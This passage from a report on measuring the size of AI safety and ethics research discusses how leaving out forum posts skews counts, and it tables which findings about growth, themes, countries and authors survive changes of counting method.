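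Conference counts leave out the preprints and forum posts that safety researchers rely on, which makes safety research look smaller and closer to ordinary machine learning than it is. The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is being expanded to include forum and blog posts, starting from an existing collection of alignment research.

The omission could also exaggerate growth. If researchers who used to post on forums now submit the same kind of work to ICML, the conference count rises even though the amount of research doesn't. This may explain part of the steep rise from a very low base, but it can't explain most of the increase, because papers from outside the dedicated safety organisations grew fastest.

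### Which findings depend on the method

| Finding | Survives a change of method? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety papers have both become more numerous | Yes | Searches, classifiers and conference counts all show it |
| Safety has grown faster than AI research | Yes | ETO, the three-conference count and *Whose Safety?* agree, though the rate varies |
| Ethics has grown faster than AI research | Partly | True in the journal databases, but not at the main AI conferences |
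| Fairness, privacy and transparency are recurring themes | Yes | They appear in most corpora |
| One of these themes dominates the field | No | Security leads in the AI Index and fairness leads at FAccT |
| Responsible AI's share of conference papers is flat | No | Sorting papers by subject shows a rise |
| The field has a particular number of papers | No | Ethics searches returned from 234 to almost 18,000, and safety counts range from 2,328 to about 45,000 |
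| The United States or China leads | No | The order changes with the subject, the language and the treatment of missing affiliations |
| Particular authors lead AI ethics | Mostly no | Floridi and Taddeo recur, but many other leading names come from irrelevant search results |
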